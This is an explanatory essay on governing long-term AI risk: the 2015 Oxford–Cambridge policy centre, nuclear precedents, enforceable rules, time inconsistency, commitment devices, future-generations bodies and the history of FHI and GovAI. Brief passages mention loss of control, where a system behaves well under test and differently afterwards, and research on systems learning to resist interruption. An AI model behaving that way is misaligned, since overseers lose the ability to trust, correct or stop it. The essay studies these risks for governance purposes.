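# Governing long-term AI risk: university research centres and policies that governments and companies enforce

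## The 2015 proposal for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre

The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center was a joint venture of the universities of Oxford and Cambridge that began in 2015. It was a policy research centre, meaning a university unit or spin-out that studies a problem in order to propose rules for it. Its founders wanted to write policies on artificial intelligence (AI) for governments and companies to adopt, and to finish them before anyone built a machine that outperforms people at most intellectual work. They had in mind long-horizon policy, meaning rules whose main benefit comes years or decades after adoption, often under other leaders. The centre was an early entrant in the field now called AI governance, the study and making of public and private rules for how people build and use AI.

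*Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the applicants' 190-word summary for the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI systems may come to exceed human abilities "in most domains of interest". It warns that unregulated development could then do great harm, both through "bad actors", such as irresponsible governments, and through the technology's unprecedented capability. Because safety strategies "may require decades to implement", it argues that work has to start before broadly superhuman, general-purpose AI becomes feasible. The centre would "formulate, analyze, and test" policies for governments, industry leaders and others to enact.

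The money came through the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit to which Elon Musk had promised $10 million in January 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered between $500,000 and $1.5 million, to be awarded by competition, for a new centre on AI policy. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists a recommended award of the maximum $1,500,000 for the Oxford–Cambridge bid, with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as director. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) gave the sum as £1m and named the hosts as Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the university closed in 2024, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to the survival of humanity.

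The joint centre's grant was the largest in the programme. Nearly 300 teams had applied, and Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports 37 winners and a total of about $7 million. Musk had capped his share of the round at $6 million. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000 because, it explained, the good proposals would otherwise have exceeded the budget. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was one of the advisers who helped it read the first applications. Musk was already an adviser to the Cambridge host, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which mentioned his role in the headline of its announcement, *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015), but outside experts reviewed the bids.

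The institute had asked for a centre that would map possible AI policies by the level at which they apply (global, national or a single organisation), by strictness (from mandatory regulation to industry guidelines) and by target (software, hardware, projects or individuals), and then rank them. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the paper behind the competition, suggests six criteria: whether compliance can be verified, whether the policy can be enforced, how much it reduces risk, whether it leaves room for desirable technology, how likely it is to be adopted, and whether it can adapt over time. The institute expected a centre to spend most of its effort on the ranking, with detailed forecasts of how AI would develop under each policy. Although enforceability was one of the suggested criteria, the applicants' own summary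 uses the verb "enacted" rather than "enforced".

### The nuclear comparison

The applicants argued for starting early by citing past high-impact technologies such as nuclear fission. They wrote that policy had often "followed implementation" in these cases, and that catastrophic risks had resulted. This account is only partly supported by the historical record.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, less than 24 hours after Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine". Russell and colleagues tell the story as a warning against confident denial. It also shows how much notice some people had, since Otto Hahn did not discover fission until December 1938. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, which began as a paper of the joint centre, describes what the scientists did with that time. Szilard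 applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. The patent was in place years before the technology but had very few strategic consequences, because intellectual property law turned out to be irrelevant in a world at war. Private persuasion worked better. Szilard got Enrico Fermi to hold back his results on graphite, which probably left the German programme dependent on a vulnerable supply of heavy water. Niels Bohr wanted to prevent an arms race by bringing in the Soviet Union as a partner. He won over Roosevelt, but Churchill blocked the plan. Ord credits the atomic scientists with significant foresight and some notable successes, but does not think they obviously did good overall.

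*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces efforts by scientists and policymakers to control atomic weapons back to 1944, before the bombing of Hiroshima. These efforts produced nothing binding. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American plan of early 1946, relied on transparency and cooperation for enforcement rather than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. On 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, Bernard Baruch presented a revised American plan to the United Nations, but it failed (Williams, 2005). This evidence suggests that the efforts of the 1940s lacked agreement more than they lacked ideas, which are mainly what a research centre supplies.

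The following decades offer a more encouraging precedent. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) describes how an American network of experts developed a theory of nuclear arms control, how the United States government used it as the basis for negotiation, and how the ideas spread to the Soviet side and became part of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Experts can therefore design a policy that rival states adopt, although the treaty came 27 years after the first bombs, and the government chose which of the experts' ideas to bring to the negotiations.

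AI also differs from the bomb in ways that matter for enforcement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published an argument that the differences outweigh the similarities, because tens of firms in many countries develop AI. Ord himself points out that AI is not a weapon as such and that the world is not on the brink of total war. RAND, an American research organisation, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as models for governing AI and found none a perfect analogue. One theme of its comparison was how governance differs between physical and non-physical assets. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a trained AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy.

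### What the applicants took for granted

The plan depended on three assumptions, and everything that happened to AI policy after 2015 bears on them.

The proposal depended first on being able to design sensible policy for a technology that did not exist. Russell and colleagues defend early work by analogy with home insurance, where a modest premium is worth paying if the chance of a fire is more than negligible. This is a good argument for funding research, but the research may not yield rules that a legislature could pass, and early results were limited. Kumar reports that around 2018 Jade Leung, a researcher in the governance programme that grew out of the centre, said the team did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations" for the near term. Leung attributed this to the uncertainty around the problem. This may be the general difficulty with designing policy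 in advance, since researchers who start early enough to make a difference know the least about the technology to be regulated.

The applicants also assumed that academics were well placed to do the designing. Adler's arms controllers are evidence in their favour, and academics have time to think and no product to sell. But companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. According to the description of one of Leung's talks from the same period, private firms were the only prominent actors with declared ambitions to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work). Open Philanthropy, a sympathetic funder, also had doubts. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), its staff thought it unlikely that they would have wanted to fund the programme's six policy and strategy projects directly. They named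 none of the six and had low confidence in this judgement, having looked at the projects only briefly. They also noticed that most multi-year projects were funded through successive one-year grants, which made planning and hiring harder.

The proposal also assumes that someone would enforce the resulting policies. The applicants did not name anyone who would check compliance or penalise a breach, though 190 words leave little room for that. Open Philanthropy worried instead that work in this field might lead to counterproductive regulation, but concluded that on balance the research would make such regulation less likely. Even a government or company that adopts a policy in good faith may later find that keeping it is against its interests, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

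### The parts of an enforceable rule

An enforceable rule has five parts: a duty, a named duty-holder, a way to detect a breach, a body with the power to act, and a consequence. Enforcement here means detecting the breach and imposing the consequence.

English restaurants, for example, must keep food that could breed harmful bacteria at 8°C or below, with some exceptions. The business that runs the restaurant is responsible for this, even if a cook left the refrigerator door open. Officers from the local council visit, usually without warning, and take the temperature of the food. The council can order improvements, and it can shut the kitchen at once if the danger to health is imminent. If the case goes to court, the business can be fined.

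Without inspections, the rule would still be law, but the council would learn of a breach when customers got food poisoning. Without a named duty-holder, the owner could blame the chef, and the chef could blame the supplier. The restaurant cannot waive its own fine, so the rule is binding, meaning that a breach has a consequence the rule-breaker cannot cancel alone. By contrast, "AI developers should take care that their systems are safe" contains a vague duty and a vague duty-holder, but no way to detect a breach and no consequence for one. Detection is likely to be the hardest part to supply for AI, because nobody has an instrument for AI safety comparable to a thermometer, where everyone agrees on what is being measured.

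### Who can cancel a rule

Policies take several legal forms. When a rule has to last for decades, it is most useful to know who can revoke it under each form.

| Form | What it is | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A law that a legislature passes | The legislature itself, later on; a court with the power to strike it down; in a federation, the federal legislature, whose law can displace a state's (pre-emption) |
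| Executive order | An instruction from a president or governor to the agencies below | The same office-holder or the next one, with a signature; a court, if the order exceeds the office's powers |
| Contract | An exchange of promises between parties | The parties together; one that walks away alone may owe damages |
| Technical standard | A specification from a standards body | The body that wrote it; any firm can also ignore it, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory |
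| Company policy | A firm's rules for itself | The firm's own management |
| Treaty | An agreement between states | The parties together; often one state alone, after giving notice |

Treaties may be less binding than some readers expect. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a major arms control success, let either side withdraw on six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002. Statutes are slower to pass than executive orders are to issue, but they tend to last longer, largely because repeal takes a majority and another political fight. A company can adopt a policy in an afternoon and drop it just as quickly.

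Lawmakers can combine company policy with law. Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that state which risks they test for and what they will do when they find them. On its own, a framework is a promise that the developer can rewrite. If a statute requires the developer to publish a framework and follow it, breaking that promise also breaks the law. However, the developer still writes the framework and may weaken it later.

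### Which models and which risks

A rule about AI has to specify who must follow it, and lawmakers have often done this by referring to the models that companies build. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because that definition shifts as the field advances, it is awkward for courts to apply, so laws usually set a compute threshold, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The rule applies if a model's training, the stage at which it learns from data, uses more computation than the threshold.

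For a language model there is a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) and 10 trillion tokens (10¹³) needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a little below the threshold of 10²⁵ in European Union law and well below the 10²⁶ in California's. Developers can calculate this number before they start training, and outsiders can roughly check it from the number of chips used and the hours they ran. But compute is only an indirect measure of danger. As methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less compute, so a model as capable as one that once crossed the threshold can fall below it.

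The long-term risks that such rules address are mainly of three kinds. One is misuse, in which a person or group deliberately does harm with an AI system, for instance by getting its help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Open Philanthropy raised this risk in 2015, when it wrote of "intentional misuse" alongside "catastrophic accidents". The usual remedies are to test what a model can do before release and to limit who can use its most dangerous abilities.

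Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. This is roughly what the applicants meant by danger from the technology itself. Loss of control makes detection even harder, because a system that behaves well during a test may behave differently afterwards.

Concentration of power means that a few people, a company or a government use AI to gain more control than courts, voters and competitors can check. The applicants came close to raising this risk when they mentioned irresponsible governments. A government that enforces rules on everyone else can't be relied on to enforce a rule against concentration of power on itself, so the fourth part of the rule, the body with the power to act, has to be outside that government's control.

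## Why long-term promises by governments and companies are hard to bind

In the 1970s, economists explained time inconsistency, the problem that someone can have good reason to make a promise but no longer have good reason to keep it when the time comes. They were mostly thinking about inflation, but the same reasoning applies to a developer that promises to stop training a dangerous model.

### Time inconsistency

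In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) argue that a government gets a worse result by picking the best available policy afresh in each period than by following a fixed rule, because people decide what to do today partly by guessing what the government will do tomorrow. This holds even if everyone agrees on the government's goals and it knows what its actions will do and when.

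One of their examples is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. If people did build there, the government would want to protect them, which would require expensive dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never build any, but people who understand its position will not believe this, because they can see that it will give in once enough houses are standing. So they build houses, and the army's engineers later build the levees. To prevent this, the government has to ban the houses.

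Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, the public gains if anyone may copy it, so a government that reconsidered its patent policy each year would cancel existing patents. Inventors would come to expect this and invent less.

The mathematics needs only two periods. Let *S* be the benefit to society, which depends on the government's policies (π₁ and π₂) and on what people do (x₁ and x₂). People choose x₁ in the first period, but with an eye to π₂, the policy they expect in the second. A government that waits until the second period and then does its best will choose π₂ so that

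∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

That is, it adjusts the policy until a further small change would bring no benefit, either directly or through the way people then behave. The best plan made in advance has an extra term:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

In the flood plain example, ∂x₁/∂π₂ measures how many more houses people build now because they expect levees later, and the square brackets contain the effect of each extra house on society. By the second period the houses are already built and the government can't change their number, so it ignores the term. The two plans agree only if the term is zero, which means either people do not respond to expected policy or their response makes no difference to society.

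Kydland and Prescott point out that policymakers can have reason to break a promise even when they consider the whole future at every step. People plan around what they expect a future officeholder to do, but once in office, that person has no reason to care about the effect those expectations have already had. For example, a central bank does best to promise stable prices and then, once firms and unions have settled wages, allow a little surprise inflation to reduce unemployment. Firms and unions expect this and settle on higher wages, so the country gets more inflation, and unemployment is no lower than it would have been with stable prices. The background paper for the economists' shared prize (Nobel Prize, 2004) treats this as a fundamental problem for many policy decisions, including tax rates.

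The flood plain problem could also arise with AI. Suppose a government announces that it will order any dangerous model off the market. If hospitals and banks already depend on the model when it proves dangerous, the order will hurt them as well as the developer, so the government will be reluctant to issue it. A developer that foresees this reluctance has less reason to be careful and some reason to sign up hospitals quickly.

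A newly elected government may have different goals from the last one, a further difficulty that Kydland and Prescott leave out by holding the government's goals fixed. In *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, a survey of research on the subject, González-Ricoy observes that politicians have strong incentives to favour policies that bring benefits before the next election and to abandon the long-term commitments they inherit. Voters know this. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill, who advocate giving far more weight to future generations, list weak commitment among the causes of short-term politics, because people who do not trust a government to keep its word will oppose spending money now for a later benefit.

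### A developer's promise to pause

Suppose a developer promises today to pause training if its tests ever show a particular danger sign. When the sign appears, continuing pays 10 units of money and pausing pays 6. Pausing still pays something because the developer can keep selling its older models. The promise is also worth 5 today if people believe it, because cautious customers sign contracts and regulators leave the company alone.

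| What happens | Gain from the promise today | Payoff when the sign appears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise, or one that nobody believes; the developer continues | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| People believe the promise and the developer keeps it | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| People believe the promise and the developer breaks it | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The developer would rather make the promise and keep it (11) than make none (10). But once it has received the 5, it does better by continuing. Customers and regulators can work this out, so they don't believe the promise, and the developer ends up with 10. It would gain from being forced to keep its promise, which is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation. Outsiders also have some grounds for doubt, since Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

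Now let an outside body impose a penalty *F* when it catches a breach, which it does with probability *p*. Breaking the promise then pays 10 − *pF* on average, while keeping it still pays 6. The developer keeps the promise if

6 > 10 − *p* × *F*, or *p* × *F* > 4

The expected penalty has to exceed the gain from breach, here 4. If the body catches 90% of breaches, the penalty must be more than 4 ÷ 0.9, or about 4.4. If it catches 10%, the penalty must be more than 40, four times everything the developer earns by continuing. A fine that large may not work, because a company cannot pay more than it has and judges tend to resist penalties far out of proportion to the offence. A firm worth 15 has no more to fear from a fine of 40 than from a fine of 15. Improving detection is usually more practical than raising the fine.

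The probability *p* is the chance that inspectors notice a breach, their agency acts on it, and the agency wins the case. If inspectors notice nine breaches in ten, the agency acts on half of those, and it wins four cases in five, then *p* is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.36, and the penalty has to exceed 11. An agency with excellent inspectors may deter very little if it rarely brings cases.

A real developer's managers care about their reputations, and its staff may resign over a broken promise, so a smaller penalty might be enough. But the gain from breach can also grow. If a rival keeps training while the developer pauses, pausing might be worth 2 instead of 6, which raises the gain from breach to 8 and doubles both required penalties. A fine that a legislature set when the industry was small may become a minor business expense. Penalties also come after the breach, which is no help if the breach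 causes a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or leaves nobody able to collect. It is safer to penalise the failure to pause than to wait for the harm.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Penalties are only useful if someone knows what to forbid. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why people tend to learn this late. A technology is easiest to change early on, before people know enough about its bad effects. By the time they do, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming", as Collingridge put it in a passage quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). One of his examples was the motor car. In its early years, a British royal commission worried chiefly about the dust it raised from untarred roads.

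A technology becomes hard to change for political reasons as much as technical ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology until whole constituencies have an interest in keeping it. A government that always does what is best in the circumstances will then accommodate them, as it would the householders already living on the flood plain.

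Policymakers get conflicting advice about when to set rules. Time inconsistency is a reason to bind everyone early, before they are tempted to break their promises. But Collingridge's dilemma implies that early rules are likely to be wrong, and Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to correct. The Oxford researchers who had no concrete recommendations ready around 2018 were at the early stage of the dilemma, when a technology's effects are still hard to predict.

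Some rules can escape this dilemma, though. A legislature can be fairly sure in advance that it will want to know which companies are training the largest models, give inspectors access, and give somebody the power to order a halt. It can bind developers to these rules before anyone knows which abilities will turn out to be dangerous, and set specific limits later. The dilemma is also a matter of degree. Governments did eventually take lead out of petrol, at considerable expense and decades after the first warnings.

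### Commitment devices

A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes people for breaking their own promises or makes breaking them impossible. Kydland and Prescott suggest making rules simple, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and slow to change except in an emergency. In their example, the United States Congress passes monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. A politician who wanted surprise inflation before an election would then have to wait two years, by which time people would expect it. In AI, however, the same wait would also apply to fixing a bad rule, and someone would need discretion to declare an emergency.

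Legislatures more often delegate the decision to an independent agency with unelected members. Central banks are the standard example, and some economists have proposed an energy agency that would set a carbon tax to meet an emissions target. González-Ricoy distinguishes agencies, which can take final decisions, from watchdogs, which can only advise and monitor. An agency can respond to new information without waiting for a vote, which matters for AI. But independence from voters does not make officials care about the distant future. González-Ricoy notes that central bankers and judges seem no less partisan than ordinary citizens, and that under delegation voters lose the power to punish an official who abandons the commitment. In survey experiments, Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews (2017) found that delegation had no observable effect on public support for long-term investment, unlike rules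 that bind politicians directly.

A supermajority rule leaves the decision with politicians but makes it harder for them to change course. In a chamber of 100 members, 51 can repeal an ordinary law. If repeal takes two-thirds, it needs 67, and any 34 can block it, even when the law is a mistake. The protection depends on where the rule is written. In 2011 the British Parliament passed a law that required two-thirds of MPs to approve an early general election. In 2019 the government could not get that many votes, so Parliament passed a new law by simple majority and held the election anyway. A rule written into a constitution is harder to get around, because constitutions rank above ordinary statutes and are usually harder to amend.

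Holding money in escrow avoids the problem of collecting a penalty. The developer gives a sum to a third party in advance and gets it back only if it keeps its promise. Since 1977, American law has similarly required surface coal mine operators to post a bond before digging, which they recover after restoring the land. In the example above, a deposit of 4.5 would hold the developer to its pause if the chance of detection were 90%. At 10%, it would have to deposit more than 40. It would presumably decline, because making its promise believable would raise its total only from 10 to 11. Governments have no real equivalent, since there is rarely a third party to hold their money. The closest is a trust fund or a tax earmarked for one purpose. A later government can still spend the money on something else, but according to González-Ricoy it will find this hard to do quietly, because everyone knows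 what the money was for.

Duties that courts can enforce let someone outside the government bring a complaint. In 1997 the Chilean Supreme Court struck down the government's approval of a large logging project in Tierra del Fuego, ruling that it threatened the constitutional right to live in an unpolluted environment. The court held that this right also protected future generations. Courts in the Philippines and the Netherlands have enforced comparable duties, but judges have generally preferred to leave environmental trade-offs to elected bodies. A precise duty with a near deadline is easier to enforce than a general one, and the claimant also needs the right to sue. For a duty on AI developers, the legislature would have to specify whether a regulator, a competitor or any member of the public could sue.

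A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Thomas Jefferson wanted all laws and constitutions to expire after 19 years, a term he calculated from mortality tables, so that the dead would not govern the living. A sunset clause limits the damage from a bad law, but it also lets opponents end a good one by doing nothing, and a company facing an expensive duty may decide to wait for it to expire. Compulsory review without automatic expiry is probably better for long-term rules. The legislature has to look at the evidence on a fixed schedule, but the rule stays in force until a majority votes to change it.

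Another way to keep a rule up to date is to write into it the conditions for changing it. González-Ricoy cites a proposal by Steffen Brunner and colleagues (2012) to let a carbon price follow new findings in climate science or new international agreements, which no single government can easily manipulate. An AI law could in principle tie its compute threshold to a published measure of what models can do. The companies affected would then put pressure on whoever produced the measure.

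### Institutions for future generations in Israel, Hungary and the United Kingdom

Several countries have tried to give the long term a permanent voice in government. Two of them soon took it away again.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The World Future Council (2016), which campaigns for such bodies, records that the commissioner, the judge Shlomo Shoham, had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee, and that the commission could initiate bills. It could also examine any bill, demand information and attach its opinion. Its most significant power was probably delay, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), because the Knesset had to give it enough time to prepare its view. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, an entry in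 a directory of sustainability councils, reports that the World Future Council has argued that the commission had an informal veto over law-making. That is plausible for a bill with a deadline, but the commission could not stop the Knesset from passing a bill after waiting for its view. The commission closed in 2006 after one term, and Shoham and a colleague later cited its cost as one reason.

The Hungarian ombudsman for future generations, established in 2008, had stronger powers. The office's main task was to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment. It could suspend the orders of government bodies and take matters to the Constitutional Court. It lost these powers in 2012, when a reorganisation reduced the ombudsman to a deputy of the country's general commissioner for rights.

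Wales took a milder approach. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to set long-term objectives and take all reasonable steps to meet them. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, the idea grew out of a duty to promote sustainable development in the first Government of Wales Act. A commissioner can review what public bodies do and make recommendations, but can't block a decision or fine anyone. A public body must publish its response and have a good reason for not following the advice. The office continued when a second commissioner took over in 2023, whereas the Israeli commission did not survive its change of personnel.

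The Climate Change Act 2008 binds the British government itself. It originally required ministers to cut the country's net greenhouse gas emissions by 80% from 1990 levels by 2050, and in 2019 Parliament raised the figure to 100%. Ministers must also set five-year limits on emissions, known as carbon budgets, about 12 years ahead, and publish plans for meeting them. An independent committee advises on the budgets and reports on progress every year, and the government must reply. In 2022 and again in 2024 the High Court ruled that the government's plans did not satisfy the Act, and ministers had to write new ones. But the court did not order any particular cut in emissions, and the Act contains no fine for missing a budget. In October 2025, after the Act's duties had been in force for almost 17 years, the Conservative Party, which had backed it in 2008, promised to repeal it.

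John and MacAskill conclude from Israel and Hungary that bodies with a veto or similarly decisive powers are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle, so they recommend starting with weaker ones. Two cases are thin evidence, but the Welsh commissioner, who has less power and has outlasted both, fits the pattern. The Climate Change Act fits it less well, since its duties are legally binding and it has lasted longest. This may be because the Act mostly requires ministers to publish numbers and explain themselves, whereas the Israeli and Hungarian offices could delay other people's business, and every use of that power gave somebody a reason to want them gone. The Act also began with support from all the main parties, and its five-year budgets turn a distant goal into near-term targets. González-Ricoy considers such targets one of the better protections for a rule that a simple majority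 could repeal.

### The democratic objection

The more effective a commitment device is, the more it restricts people who had no say in adopting it, such as voters in 2050 living under a rule their parents entrenched. *Constitutions and Future Generations* argues that restrictions on amendment reduce each generation's freedom to adopt its own rules by simple majority, and that the tools that give future people the strongest guarantees also restrict them.

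The political theorist Ludvig Beckman denies that one generation's laws can bind the next. He argues that only people alive in the future can enforce a law then, so no law applies to them unless they affirm it. Axel Gosseries replies that generations overlap, so under a two-thirds rule the young need the agreement of many of the old to change a law. This seems right, so the objection to binding later generations needs an answer.

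*Designing institutions for future generations* (González-Ricoy and Gosseries, 2016) argues that an institution that really does protect future people might be legitimate without their authorisation, just as a doctor may operate on an unconscious patient without consent if the operation protects the patient's interests. The analogy only partly holds, because the patient usually wakes up and can complain, whereas nobody can contradict an official who claims to speak for the unborn. The political theorist Anja Karnein warns that officials may use such claims to avoid their duties to the living.

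In his later survey, González-Ricoy adds that existing institutions need justifying too. Leaving everything to the next simple majority also gives some people power over others, because the current majority can seriously harm people who can't vote yet. He also thinks the objection is weaker if entrenched rules protect only basic needs, which are unlikely to change. People in 2050 will almost certainly want protection from engineered pandemics. It is much less certain that they will want a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a country that put that number in its constitution would probably regret it.

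The same distinction helps with the risk of locking a mistake into law. A general principle stays useful longer than a specific rule because courts can reinterpret it as circumstances change. It is also harder to enforce, because a developer's lawyers can reinterpret it too. González-Ricoy accepts this trade-off, since rules that are easy to adapt create loopholes and nobody can foresee every contingency. None of his remedies completely removes the loss to later voters, and he does not claim that they do.

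John and MacAskill do not discuss the objection separately, but their proposals partly answer it. None of their early reforms gives anyone a veto over elected legislators. One is a permanent assembly of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot, who would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Another is a statement of long-term effects to accompany new legislation. The statement might carry no penalty beyond embarrassment, or it might require legislators to pay an insurance premium against the expected damage. In the condition above, embarrassment is a small *F*, and its size depends on whether anyone reads the statement.

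John and MacAskill suggest that, much later, a country might create an upper house devoted to future generations. Both houses would have to pass every law, so neither present nor future people's interests could dominate, and a constitution would protect the basic rights of both groups. To keep members of the upper house honest, the state would set their pensions decades later, according to how well things had turned out. In one version, the upper house sitting at that later time would decide, knowing that its own successors would judge it in turn. The pension responds to time inconsistency by giving today's legislators a personal stake in what happens long after they leave office. But it is itself a long-term promise by a government, and a later legislature could cancel it. John and MacAskill call the proposal speculative and say it would need a more future-oriented culture than any modern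 nation has.

The democratic objection, that binding promises restrict future voters, is much weaker for promises made by companies than for those made by governments. If a legislature requires a developer to keep its pledge to pause, future voters can still have the law repealed. Because repeal is possible, the developer may spend money campaigning for it.

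## University centres on AI policy since 2005: hosts, money and staff

Many of the first people in Britain who tried to work out how a legislature could hold AI companies to their promises were at a few small policy research centres at Oxford and Cambridge. These centres shared staff and funders, and for a while ran one centre jointly. How far outsiders should rely on their advice depends partly on who hosted and funded the centres and where their researchers went to work next.

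### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, a computer consultant turned philanthropist. The money came through the interdisciplinary school at Oxford that now bears Martin's name. The fullest history of the institute is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Sandberg (2024), one of Bostrom's earliest hires. Sandberg warns that his account "will not be unbiased", though he is fairly frank about the institute's failures.

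At first Bostrom had only three salaried researchers, and Sandberg recalls that they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Much of it was on the ethics of human enhancement, which the European Union was funding. AI became the main subject almost by accident, through a book Bostrom began in 2009 about threats to humanity's survival. Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014).

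The early backers whom Sandberg lists gave about £4.4 million up to 2016. Martin's school provided £2.5 million of this, the reinsurance company Amlin £0.9 million (for research on flaws in the risk models that insurers share), and private donors most of the rest. Open Philanthropy then made two grants, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, which together were more than three times the earlier total. The institute reached about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. But a large part of the 2018 grant went unspent, because the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped hiring for it altogether.

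### Cambridge, and the centre that both universities shared

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) started at Cambridge in 2012. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the administrator of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, helped set it up and became its founding executive director.

Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh then led the Strategic AI Research Centre, the joint venture that won the Future of Life Institute's grant in July 2015. Sandberg puts its start in 2016, which is probably when the staff arrived. The Future of Humanity Institute's news page *US IARPA Director Jason Matheny visits* announced that the centre had hired Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher, and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy.

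The joint centre produced little under its own name. Kumar lists two workshops in Oxford and three papers, all dated April 2016. Bostrom wrote about whether AI developers should share their research openly, and Toby Ord drafted his history of the atomic bomb. The third paper, by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind, was about how to build a learning system that does not learn to resist interruption, and it got the most press. One workshop covered the control of advanced AI, including the idea of developing it internationally on the model of the space station. The other covered policies for responsible development. This groundwork was useful, but none of the papers was a draft rule of the kind the applicants had promised. Kumar's list dates from September 2016, only 14 months after the award, so it may miss later work.

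Nobody seems to have announced the end of the joint centre. By 2017 the governance programme that grew out of it was called the Governance of AI Program, and the old name probably fell out of use at about that time. The joint centre's web page stayed online until 2024, but this is weak evidence that the centre was still active, because the institute lost the ability to update its site in 2022. The successor organisation traces its origins to the Oxford programme and a group at Yale, without mentioning the joint centre. It does descend from the joint centre, however, since Kumar lists helping to set up the Yale group among the centre's projects.

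In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a charity, gave Cambridge £10 million for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, about ten times the joint centre's grant. According to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), researchers at CSER and at Cambridge's humanities research centre developed the proposal, but the new centre would be separate, with the philosopher Huw Price as director. It would study short-term and long-term questions about AI. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) lists Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley as partners.

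### GovAI leaves the university

Bostrom's group came to think that solving the technical problem of safe AI might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to choose to use the solution. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, came from Yale to lead its work on this second problem. His programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 and grew into the institute's largest team.

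That year Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, a list of problems for the new field to work on. In an interview that Kumar quotes, he divided them in much the same way: what the technology could plausibly become, how companies and governments will pursue their own interests in it, and what arrangements humanity should aim for. GovAI says that the agenda "helped define and shape" the field. GovAI is describing its own work, but the claim is believable because few others were publishing on the subject.

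In 2021 GovAI left Oxford and became an independent non-profit. Sandberg attributes the move to bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy. The move also meant that GovAI survived when its former parent, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024.

### The closure in April 2024

In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring. Senior researchers left, and so did most of a promising group of junior ones. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The Future of Humanity Institute itself blamed "administrative headwinds". Sandberg is blunter and writes of "gradual suffocation". In one case, after both the funder and the university had approved a small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into an account from which the institute could spend it. (An administrator proposed this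 as a unit of measurement, the "Oxford".)

Sandberg also criticises his own institute for putting too little effort into university politics and for badly misjudging, several times, how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. He says it kept the informal habits of a group of four after it had grown to 40. He advises anyone starting a similar institute to shield eccentric researchers from the university's bureaucracy, but not to ignore institutional politics.

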